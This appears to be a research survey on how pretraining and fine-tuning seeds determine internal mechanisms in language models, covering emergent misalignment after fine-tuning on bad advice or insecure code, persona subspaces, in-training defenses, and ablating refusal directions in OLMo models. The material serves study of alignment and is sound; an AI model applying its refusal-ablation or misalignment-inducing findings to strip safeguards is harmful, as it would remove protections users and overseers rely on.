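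A model can add two numbers modulo 5 with a lookup table that holds a separate list of five scores for each of the 25 pairs of numbers. It can also use a shared rule with a single list of five scores, where position 0 holds the high score. To score a candidate answer $y$ to $a + b$, the rule reads the list at position $y - a - b$ modulo 5. The two methods give identical probabilities on every pair.

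The table allows more independent local changes than the rule. Each list has $p$ scores, but adding the same constant to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged, so each list allows only $p - 1$ independent changes. The table has $p^2$ lists and therefore allows $p^2(p-1)$ changes, while the rule allows $p - 1$. For $p = 5$, the table allows 100 and the rule allows 4.

Suppose someone retrains both models to answer 2 + 2 with 0. The model with the table can change its list for 2 + 2 and leave the other 24 sums alone. The model with the shared rule has to move the rule's high score from position 0 to position 1, which makes every sum one too high. No test of the original models' answers could have predicted which model would change only one sum and which would change them all.

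Lžičař confirmed the counts in trained networks, but in the cases checked, networks with random weights gave the same counts. The counts therefore describe the changes an experimenter permits and are not evidence of what training discovered. Fine-tuning could still alter one sum at a time in a network that follows the shared rule, if every weight can change. Lžičař also says that the framework does not predict training dynamics or infer a mechanism from predictions. Even direct inspection may not identify a single algorithm, since Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that algorithms and circuits have a many-to-many relationship.

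### How the starting point selects a solution

An example with two weights shows how training picks one solution out of many. Suppose a model gives bad advice to the extent that the score

$$s = w_g x_g + w_m x_m$$

is high. The signal $x_g$ stands for a generally reckless adviser and is present on every prompt. The signal $x_m$ is present only on medical prompts. Both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning on medical prompts alone pushes the score to 1. Any weights that satisfy $w_g x_g + w_m x_m = 1$ fit the training data perfectly. With a squared-error loss, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its signal and ends at the solution closest to the start.

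| Strength of general and medical signals | Final $w_g$ and $w_m$ | Score on medical prompts | Score on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 |

The three models were fine-tuned with the same objective and data and behave identically on medical prompts. They behave differently on other prompts only because pretraining left them with signals of different strengths. Their mechanisms also differ. Ablating the general signal removes 90% of the medical score in the second model and 10% in the third.

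The guarantee that training ends at the closest solution holds for linear models with squared error, but language models are not linear. Developers also usually train with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. In the second row, Adam would move both weights equally, to 0.25, and the score on other prompts would be 0.75 instead of 0.9. The result still depends on the signals the model already has, and these may differ even between pretraining runs that vary only in their random seed.

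### Fine-tuning reuses existing machinery

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested the fourth step directly by controlling what small transformers saw in pretraining. They pretrained the models to count letters in artificial strings, most often the letter a, and then fine-tuned them to count b. Some or all of the fine-tuning strings contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer on those strings by counting a and adding one.

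The fine-tuning objective was the same throughout, but the rule the models learned depended on their pretraining. When only 0.1% of the counting examples in pretraining had involved b, the fine-tuned models generally relied on the shortcut and failed on strings where it didn't work. They learned to count b properly only with a higher learning rate and fine-tuning data that sometimes didn't fit the shortcut. When b had made up 10% or 30% of the examples, the models learned to count it properly even if most of the fine-tuning strings fitted the shortcut.

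Models that had learned the shortcut still contained the old ability. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored their ability to count "a" and damaged the new behaviour. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing capability a wrapper, which is a compact mechanism in the terms used here.

A second experiment used models trained on simple English stories and then fine-tuned not to write plot twists. Two of the fine-tunes cut twists to 12% of stories. Thirty steps of training to bring twists back raised the rates to 44% and 56%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31%. The fine-tuned models seem to have kept most of what they needed to write a twist.

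There is similar evidence from a larger model. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied entity tracking in Llama-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt states which object is in each of seven boxes, and the model must name the object in one of them. Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched the full model's accuracy. They then tested the same heads, without any new search, in three fine-tuned versions of the model:

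| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original circuit accounts for 88 to 97% of the fine-tuned models' performance, while random sets of heads of the same size scored at most 1%. The circuit's groups of heads also kept the same functions. The improvement came largely from steps that existed before fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues took the heads that fetch the answer in an arithmetic-tuned model and copied their outputs into Llama-7B, whose accuracy rose to the fine-tuned level.

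But the reused mechanism was larger in the two arithmetic-tuned models, where fresh searches found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly all of the original 72. Prakash and colleagues also left every MLP block intact in these tests, so the results can't show whether fine-tuning changed the computation there. The study covers one task and three fine-tunes, none of which trained the model specifically to track entities.

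### A persona structure that precedes the fine-tune

In both of those studies, fine-tuning reused an ability. Nadaf investigated whether emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct likewise reuses a representation of character. Nadaf extracted this representation before any harmful fine-tuning, so that training could not have produced it.

The model first wrote an answer under a neutral system prompt. It then processed the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the words were identical, any difference in the residual stream reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf averaged this difference over the answer's tokens, repeated the procedure for many pairs of prompts, and kept the four strongest directions in each of four domains, including code. Each domain's directions span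 a four-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

The four subspaces had an average overlap of 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Writing style could explain part of this overlap, since a reckless speaker may also sound different. But the shared persona subspace had an overlap of only 0.18 with a subspace built from contrasts in style.

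Nadaf then tested whether the persona subspace matters causally by ablating all of its directions at once, on every forward pass throughout training. This reduced the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning from 27.7% to 0.0%. Ablating a random subspace with the same number of dimensions instead gave a rate of 27.5%, though this control is imperfect because the random subspace probably carried much less of the model's activity. The persona subspace also overlaps with a direction associated with the model's ordinary assistant character, but excluding that direction from the subspace before the ablation did not change the result.

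The converse experiment added the subspace's direction to the original model, with no fine-tuning. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect. At the highest of these strengths, the model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one.

Intervening on the weights instead of the activations barely changed the misalignment rate. Nadaf removed the subspace from the gradient of the matrices that write to the residual stream, so that training could not directly change what they write along it. The misalignment rate was 26.6% with this filter and 26.7% without it. Training may have changed the output along the subspace indirectly, through the inputs to these matrices. If $W$ is one of these matrices, $x$ is its input, and the columns of $U$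 are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the output along the subspace is $U^\top W x$. The filter holds $U^\top W$ fixed, but training can still change $x$ through earlier layers.

The subspace also matters less once training has finished. Ablating it only when the fine-tuned model generates answers removed 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17 to 52%). This suggests that the finished mechanism is more diffuse than the training experiment indicates, though ablation at this stage may just be a weaker intervention.

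Ablating the subspace during training prevented the broad misbehaviour, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow one. Nadaf's measure of how consistently the model gave the bad advice it had been trained to give fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The experiment can't show whether the subspace represents misaligned characters in particular or whether the model needs it to play any bad character. Nadaf also calculated the broad and narrow measures from the same alignment scores, so the narrow result is not independent evidence.

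All of Nadaf's own measurements come from one model and one fine-tuning method, LoRA. Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Drake and Eberstadt in which the same kind of ablation reduced misalignment at two other model sizes. In that study, though, whether misalignment appeared at all depended on the fine-tuning method and its capacity. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a finished chat model, so either pretraining or later safety training may have produced it.

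### Do all harmful fine-tunes use the same direction?

A model can have a persona subspace before fine-tuning without every harmful dataset moving the model along it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared misalignment directions in fine-tuned models. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Ablating the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice increased its misalignment.

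This conflicts with Soligo and colleagues' earlier claim that different datasets produce nearly the same direction. It conflicts less with Nadaf's finding that code shares a persona subspace with the other domains in the frozen model. That subspace could be available for every dataset even if insecure code mostly changes the model in other ways. Finding out would require repeating Nadaf's causal tests on a code-trained model.

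Li and colleagues propose that misalignment instead spreads according to similarity. They measured how far the original model's internal state on each of 822 user prompts was from its average state on the training prompts. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. The −0.73 is inflated because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the best layer. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that internal states from before the harmful fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50% of the variance in alignment scores after it.

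Both explanations fit the fourth step of the argument. They differ on which part of the original model determines the spread, a persona or the similarity between prompts.

### Is the general solution cheaper?

Neither explanation accounts for why a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice becomes misaligned more generally, instead of just learning to give bad medical advice. Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed an answer in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). According to the summary in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), general misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and requires a smaller change to the weights, as measured by the norm of the change.

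The two-weight example shows how the general solution could require a smaller weight change than the narrow one. When the general signal is three times as strong as the medical one, gradient descent moves the weights a distance of $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.32$. A purely narrow solution needs $w_g = 0$ and $w_m = 1$, a distance of 1. When the medical signal is instead three times as strong as the general one, the narrow solution is only 0.33 away, almost the same distance as the closest solution. So whether the general solution requires a smaller change depends on how strong pretraining has made the general signal.

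One of Nadaf's measurements fits this. The loss curved about seven times as sharply along weight directions associated with the persona as along random directions. When curvature is high, a small weight change has a large effect, as it does when the signal is strong in the example. But Nadaf derived those directions from models that were already misaligned, which may have selected for directions with high curvature.

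If cost is what favours the general solution, data that rules it out should leave the narrow one. Kaczér and colleagues' experiments come close to testing this, though they did not measure the norms. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmful data from four fields and tried several ways to prevent broad misalignment. The most successful overall mixed in 5% of ordinary, harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models predicted them much worse than the aligned model did. With medical data the results were:

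| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data only | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| With 5% random harmless data | 4.42% | 52.00% |
| With 5% selected harmless data | 1.48% | 52.35% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs | 1.58% | 35.77% |

A mostly narrow solution therefore exists in this model, and ordinary training can reach it. Training on the harmful data alone did not favour it, because those examples fit the narrow and general solutions equally well. The drift penalty reduced the general misbehaviour about as much as the selected data did, but it also suppressed much of the narrow behaviour. Each figure comes from a single run.

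Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution without changing the data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, then looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss was also better aligned on other topics. With 24 test questions, some pairs differed in alignment by 16 or 17 points out of 100. With 200 or more questions, the largest difference was about 4 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. This is weak evidence that the general solution is the default, because the runs all started from the same weights and, as Zhang and colleagues note, may all have reached the same minimum.

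The claim about stability is harder to assess. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that a model kept narrow by a drift penalty became broadly misaligned after a little training without the penalty. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) shows that such tests can easily mislead. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, though this was largely an effect of response length. Once the lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

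The order in which the behaviours appear is the main difficulty for the view that models learn the broad solution because it needs a smaller weight change. In the two-weight example, both weights grow in a fixed ratio, so broad misbehaviour should begin as soon as the narrow behaviour does. Schreiber and Goldstein found a delay instead. In the seven runs of open models where insecure code caused broad misalignment, the model had on average learned 93% of the narrow task at the last checkpoint before the misalignment became statistically significant. Some of the delay may only reflect how hard it is to detect a small rise in misalignment. If the rest is real, these models first found a largely narrow solution and moved to a broad one later, so the smaller weight change cannot by itself explain why they end up with the broad one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as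 still contested, with no way yet to test the competing explanations against one another.

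## How much does the random seed change?

Two models with the same architecture and pretraining data can still have different internal signals when fine-tuning begins, because their random seeds differed. The pretraining seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the pretraining data. The fine-tuning seed fixes the order of the fine-tuning data and, with LoRA, the random starting values of the matrix $A$. Each new pretraining seed requires training a model from scratch, so the evidence about pretraining seeds comes from small models. Studies of models with billions of parameters usually fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model.

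### The pretraining lottery

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about an artificial world of 5,175 cities. The statements named each city only by a code, as in `dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728`, so a model could learn the cities' relative positions only from distances and similar facts. Every model had six layers and trained on the same data for the same number of steps. Only the initial weights and the data order differed.

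Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task. Given four cities, the model had to state, to within 10 degrees, the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In every training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The generalisation test mixed the two groups, so a model needed something like a single map of all the cities.

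The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always giving the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park counted a model as generalising only if it scored above 0.205, and 216 of the 278 models did not. Only 15 scored 0.30 or more. Each model's score here is its best at any point in fine-tuning, and some models later lost much of that accuracy. On questions of the kind they had trained on, the median model scored 0.89, and many models that failed the mixed questions did as well as the models that passed.

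Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would generalise. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that generalised best. In a stricter check, Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models, starting each from the checkpoint where it first reached the same set loss, and the scores still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

They also fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 fine-tuning seeds each, which changed only the order of the fine-tuning data:

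| Original score of the pretrained model | Lowest of 14 | Median | Highest of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or more | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 0.205 to 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Below 0.205 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Below 0.205 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The pretraining seed accounts for 89.9% of the variance in this table. That share is inflated, because Yang and Park picked the seven models to span the whole range. They repeated the exercise with 43 randomly chosen models and ten fine-tuning seeds each. The standard deviation was 0.036 between pretraining seeds and 0.021 between fine-tuning seeds, so the pretraining seed's share was

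$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{fine}}^2} \approx \frac{0.036^2}{0.036^2 + 0.021^2},$$

or about three quarters (73.6% before rounding).

The fine-tuning seed mattered most for models near the threshold. One of them scored 0.09 with one data order and 0.31 with another. A researcher who had only that model would conclude that the fine-tuning seed decides the outcome. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying models throughout training, cites earlier work in which training runs with different seeds near such thresholds formed separate clusters with different internal mechanisms. The same sensitivity may explain why emergent misalignment appeared inconsistently in the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested.

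Neither the initial weights nor the data order alone determined how well a pretraining seed scored. Yang and Park took ten of the models and combined each one's initial weights with every other one's data order, pretraining 90 more models. A seed's original score predicted neither how its initial weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12) nor how its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). The best new combination scored 0.36, though the two seeds it came from had scored only 0.30 and 0.25. With only ten seeds, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

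### Moving a representation between models

To test whether the models' maps of the cities caused the difference in scores, Yang and Park ran a separate version of the experiment. They converted each city's true coordinates into a vector and added it to the residual stream throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent vector for the wrong location, accuracy stayed at 0.17. The gain therefore came from the geometry, not just from giving each city a distinct vector.

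No ordinary pretraining run gets the true coordinates, so the more informative experiment used a map that another model had learned. Yang and Park took one of the three best models as a teacher and two failing models as recipients. They continued each recipient's pretraining on ordinary text with an extra loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{RD}} = \lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\rVert^2,$$

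which pulls the recipient's internal state after layer 5 toward the teacher's state on the same text. They kept this loss on while fine-tuning the recipient on the angle task. This is representation distillation. For comparison, they distilled the teacher's behaviour, by training the recipient to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the same pretraining text.

| Intervention | Recipient A | Recipient B |
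|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for drifting from the recipient's own representation | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Distilling the teacher's behaviour | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Distilling the teacher's behaviour, at five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Distilling the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The most important result here is that behaviour distillation failed. The recipients learned to imitate the teacher, and the KL divergence between their predictions and the teacher's (zero for identical predictions) fell from 0.06 to 0.03 in one recipient and from 0.10 to 0.02 in the other. But they still fine-tuned as badly as before. So two models can make nearly the same predictions on the pretraining text and still differ internally in a way that determines what fine-tuning can achieve.

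The quality of the transferred map also mattered. Yang and Park distilled each of 274 teachers into the same failing model, and the model's score after distillation correlated at 0.70 with how well the teacher generalised when fine-tuned under a drift penalty. But even the longer procedure in the table raised recipients' scores only to about 0.28, far below the 0.90 possible with the true coordinates.

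Representation distillation could even join two maps that pretraining had kept apart. Yang and Park pretrained some models without any statements relating the Americas to the rest of the world, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs from these models generalised. Adding the missing statements after pretraining helped in none of 25 runs. Distilling the representation of a model that had seen mixed statements raised the score from 0.08 to 0.32.

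### Why the models that generalised changed least

Yang and Park found that models whose weights changed less in total during fine-tuning tended to generalise better, with a correlation of −0.40 between weight change and generalisation across 276 models. The difference was in the embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and layers 1 to 5, which changed 5 to 15% less in models that generalised well than in typical ones. Layer 6 and the output matrix changed by similar amounts in all the models.

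Their explanation is that a model with a good map of the cities only has to learn to read an angle off it. A model with a poor map can also fit the training examples, but gradient descent does this by reshaping the map, which takes larger changes in the layers that hold it. No training example mixes the two groups, so the data does little to make the reshaped map place the Americas correctly relative to everywhere else. Similarly, in the earlier two-weight example, a strong existing signal meant that a small change in the weights was enough.

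If this is right, a model with a poor map should fail to learn the task at all when it can't reshape the map. Yang and Park fine-tuned all 278 models again with a penalty on changes to the layer-5 state. Accuracy on the familiar kind of question, which had been high for most models, now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with generalisation rose from 0.51 to 0.67. In a smaller test, the penalty restored generalisation in a model that had generalised well partway through ordinary fine-tuning and then stopped, while two models with poor maps stayed near chance.

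This is good evidence that the pretraining seed changes a model's representations and that the representations affect what fine-tuning can do. It doesn't show how compact the fine-tuned mechanisms are, because Yang and Park measured accuracy and internal states but did not count how many heads or directions they would have to ablate to stop a fine-tuned model from computing angles. A small weight change doesn't imply a compact mechanism either. Yang and Park also calculated the participation ratio of each pretrained model's representation of the cities, which estimates how many dimensions the representation uses, along with several other summaries of its geometry. None of these measures had a correlation with generalisation stronger than 0.16, positive or negative.

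*Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) comes closer to measuring mechanisms, because it compares seeds by intervening on the models. It covers models that have to resolve conflicting information in their context, with three seeds for each of 25 training settings. A score from 0 to 1 measures which way an intervention pushes the model's preference. The scores differed by more than 0.3 across the three seeds in 13 settings, and the direction differed between seeds in eight. The largest gap was 0.88, compared with a sampling error of about 0.025. Rerunning a seed reproduced the training exactly, so the differences came from the seeds, not hardware noise.

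### Pretraining seeds in language models

Pythia is a family of open language models. For some sizes, its developers released ten pretraining runs that differ only in the seed. Yang and Park used the versions with 160 and 410 million parameters. They fine-tuned each on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country the city is in. For 240 of 400 people, the training text also included the two-step question of which country the person lives in. They then tested the models on that question for the other 160 people.

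With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. Yang and Park then distilled a strong seed's representation into the worst 160-million-parameter model. At layer 10 of 12, this raised its accuracy from 0.22 to 0.40. A penalty that kept the model near its original state reached only 0.26. At layer 2, representation distillation added nothing beyond the penalty. In the larger models, it beat the penalty in 22 of 24 settings at layers 20 and 22. Behaviour distillation again did little, even though the models agreed with the teacher on 92 to 96% of next tokens after training.

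How good a pretraining seed is depends on how the model is fine-tuned. The best 410-million-parameter teacher scored 0.48 when fine-tuned with a drift penalty but only 0.30 without it, near the bottom of the range. Its representation was useful, but ordinary fine-tuning failed to use it.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found more agreement between seeds in a much simpler component, the 1-back head. This is an attention head that attends mainly to the token just before the current one. Trott measured how much each head attended to the previous token at 16 points in pretraining, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters.

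The heads appeared at almost the same time in every seed, after about 1,000 steps (two billion tokens). A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the strongest 1-back attention across all model sizes and seeds. The trajectories of same-size models with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.99. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply.

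The heads' location was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest 1-back heads formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, since heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, but a different layer can matter because it determines which later components can use the head's output. Trott measured only where the heads attended and did not ablate them, so the results can't show whether the heads serve the same function in every seed.

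In an even smaller model, the agreement seems to extend to the overall organisation. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer, three-million-parameter transformer with four seeds in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They measured how strongly each of its 16 heads was involved in predicting particular tokens, and plotted tokens with similar profiles close together. The plots looked much alike for all four seeds and developed in much the same way over training. The comparison is mostly visual, though, and this model has no MLP blocks.

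### Fine-tuning seeds on one pretrained model

Fine-tunes of a single pretrained model can look completely different in their weights and very similar in their activations. Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni, an open model that takes in video, audio and text, to predict the brain activity of people watching television and films. They trained 15 LoRA versions that differed only in the fine-tuning seed and compared all 105 pairs:

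| What they compared | Average agreement between seeds |
|---|---|
| Weight changes | 0.026 |
| Change in the output of a single module | 0.151 |
| Change in the internal state after 1 layer | 0.355 |
| Change in the internal state after 16 layers | 0.595 |
| Change in the internal state at layer 32, where the predictions are read out | 0.860 |

The first figure says almost nothing about mechanisms, because LoRA would produce it whatever the models had learned. Leaving out the scale factor, the updates from two seeds are $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$, and their cosine similarity depends on

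$$\langle B_1A_1,\, B_2A_2\rangle = \operatorname{tr}\bigl(B_1^\top B_2\, A_2A_1^\top\bigr).$$

The rows of $A_1$ and $A_2$ start as random vectors with thousands of dimensions and change little in training. Random vectors with that many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so $A_2A_1^\top$ is close to zero. The cosine between $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ is therefore also close to zero for almost any $B_1$ and $B_2$.

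Perpendicular updates can still have the same effect. Suppose two coordinates of the internal state are both 1 on medical prompts and both 0 on all other real text. One update reads only the first coordinate, and the other reads only the second. The corresponding vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, but the two models respond identically to every real prompt. Their responses would differ only on an artificial input that gives the two coordinates different values.

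The 15 models may reach similar features at layer 32, where agreement was 0.86, through partly different computations. The training objective acts on the state at that layer, through the readout that predicts brain activity, so it pushes all the models toward similar features there. It puts less pressure on the layers in between, where agreement was lower. Ying and colleagues did not ablate components to test whether the computations differ.

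Nadaf found similar convergence in emergent misalignment. Three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice, shifted the model's internal state in nearly the same direction. An index of shared direction was 0.90 for the three fine-tunes, compared with 0.11 for random LoRA updates of the same size, and it stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 across the 24 layers measured. Training on bad financial advice also made misaligned answers to medical questions more likely, and vice versa.

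These three models differ in their training data as well as their seeds, so their agreement is more impressive than agreement across seeds alone would be. But all three datasets consist of reckless advice, and Li and colleagues found in a different model that the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code can be almost perpendicular. Nadaf's result also covers only the direction of the change, not how much of the behaviour depends on it. Ablating the persona subspace in a finished model removed only about a third of the misalignment, so models that share a direction might still differ in how much their behaviour depends on it.

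Behaviour that the training data directly targets seems to vary less between fine-tuning seeds than other behaviour. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used LoRA to train a model to reason in Greek, and repeated one configuration with three seeds. All three models reasoned in Greek essentially all the time. Their average accuracy on Greek test questions was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a larger spread than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured. Much of the variation came from logic questions. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognised as true from 85% to 17%, because it answered "unknown" more often. That looks more like a change in the model's default answer than a loss of reasoning ability.

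Models fine-tuned with different seeds can also be about equally accurate but give different answers. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85% and varied by about a quarter of a percentage point, but pairs of models disagreed on about 5% of the questions. On a test of word meaning, where accuracy averaged 68%, they disagreed on 21%. These figures compare only the models' answers, so they don't show whether models that agree use the same mechanism.

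### The clock and the pizza

Whether two seeds produce the same mechanism also depends on how finely we describe it. A well-known example comes from small networks trained on modular addition. Earlier work had found networks that place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and add their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

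*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that similar networks often average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling that gives 420 degrees, the same total as adding the angles, which is the position of 2. This "pizza" method fails when the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, as 8 and 2 are, because the midpoint is then at the centre and has no direction. Networks often compensate by running several imperfect copies in parallel, with the numbers arranged differently around each circle. The method a network learned could change abruptly as its width and the strength of its attention varied.

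For a while this was a standard example of networks that learn different algorithms for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then argued that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm that differ in their low-level arithmetic. In both kinds of network, groups of neurons respond to sets of roughly evenly spaced numbers. Each group narrows down the possible answers, and together the groups identify the right one, much as you can identify a number from 0 to 11 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. After a suitable relabelling of the numbers, the pizza neurons looked almost identical to simpler ones.

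Each description is useful for a different purpose. Someone studying how networks solve modular addition in general can treat the two as the same, but the difference matters when disabling the computation by editing particular neurons, because the edit has to match the arithmetic the network uses.

### What would reconcile these results

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when pretraining seeds are separated from fine-tuning seeds. Yang and Park found large differences between models that were pretrained separately, while Nadaf and Ying et al. found close agreement between fine-tunes of the same pretrained weights. Both results would follow if pretraining determined which representations were available and fine-tuning mostly selected from them. Of the seven models fine-tuned with 14 seeds each, all but the three near the threshold fit this explanation.

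The studies also could not have measured the same thing. Nadaf's index compares directions in a single coordinate system, which the three fine-tunes inherited from their shared starting model. Separately pretrained models don't share a coordinate system, since one may store along its first axis what another stores along its fiftieth. A low cosine between their refusal directions would therefore be weak evidence that their mechanisms differ. To compare such models, researchers must either match the coordinates first or use a measure that doesn't depend on coordinates, such as the share of refusals that remain after ablating each model's own best direction.

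None of these studies applied such a measure to both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. A direct test would be to fine-tune several pretraining runs of one language model to refuse harmful requests, using several fine-tuning seeds for each, and count how many heads or directions must be removed to eliminate 80% of each resulting model's refusals. The calculation that put pretraining's share of the variation in Yang and Park's accuracy scores at three quarters would then give its share of the variation in compactness. If that share were again large, developers could not expect to make a diffuse mechanism compact, or the reverse, by rerunning the fine-tune with a new seed. If it were small, models with nearly the same refusal direction could still differ in how many backups they have for it, and the agreement that Nadaf found would be little help in predicting how easily someone could switch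 the behaviour off.

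## When in training is the mechanism fixed?

Fine-tunes of one pretrained model can converge on nearly the same direction, so the direction may settle early in training. Researchers can test this by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The answer depends on which property of the mechanism they track. For example, the share of the behaviour that depends on a direction can keep changing after the direction itself has settled. The attention heads that produce a behaviour can also change while the behaviour stays the same.

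### Refusal across released checkpoints

The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models from several stages of training. Labunets compared five checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter OLMo-2: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO, an intermediate checkpoint from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR, in which an automatic check scores the answers), and the final chat model. For each one, Labunets calculated a refusal direction using 60 harmful prompts and measured how much ablating it lowered the refusal rate on those prompts.

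The base model refused almost nothing, so ablation had little to remove. All four later checkpoints refused nearly every prompt. Ablation already worked at the SFT checkpoint, but it removed substantially more refusals at the DPO, RLVR and final checkpoints. The direction barely moved over these stages and its stable rank stayed about the same, so neither can explain why the SFT model kept more of its refusals after ablation. Later training may have made the model depend more on the direction, or weakened other routes to refusal.

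Labunets warns against attributing the increase to DPO, because the released checkpoints differ in data and optimisation history as well as objective. The test also favoured ablation, because it used the same prompts to find the direction and to evaluate it.

A base model that doesn't refuse could still contain a precursor of the refusal direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) looked for one in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 by using the same contrast between prompts to calculate a direction in the base model and another in the chat model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.155. Unrelated directions would typically score about 0.012, and 95% of random directions matched to the model's activity scored below 0.070, so the base model had a weak precursor. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the precursor settled into its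 final form, but its similarity to the eventual refusal direction stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so further pretraining of this kind was not bringing the model closer to refusal.

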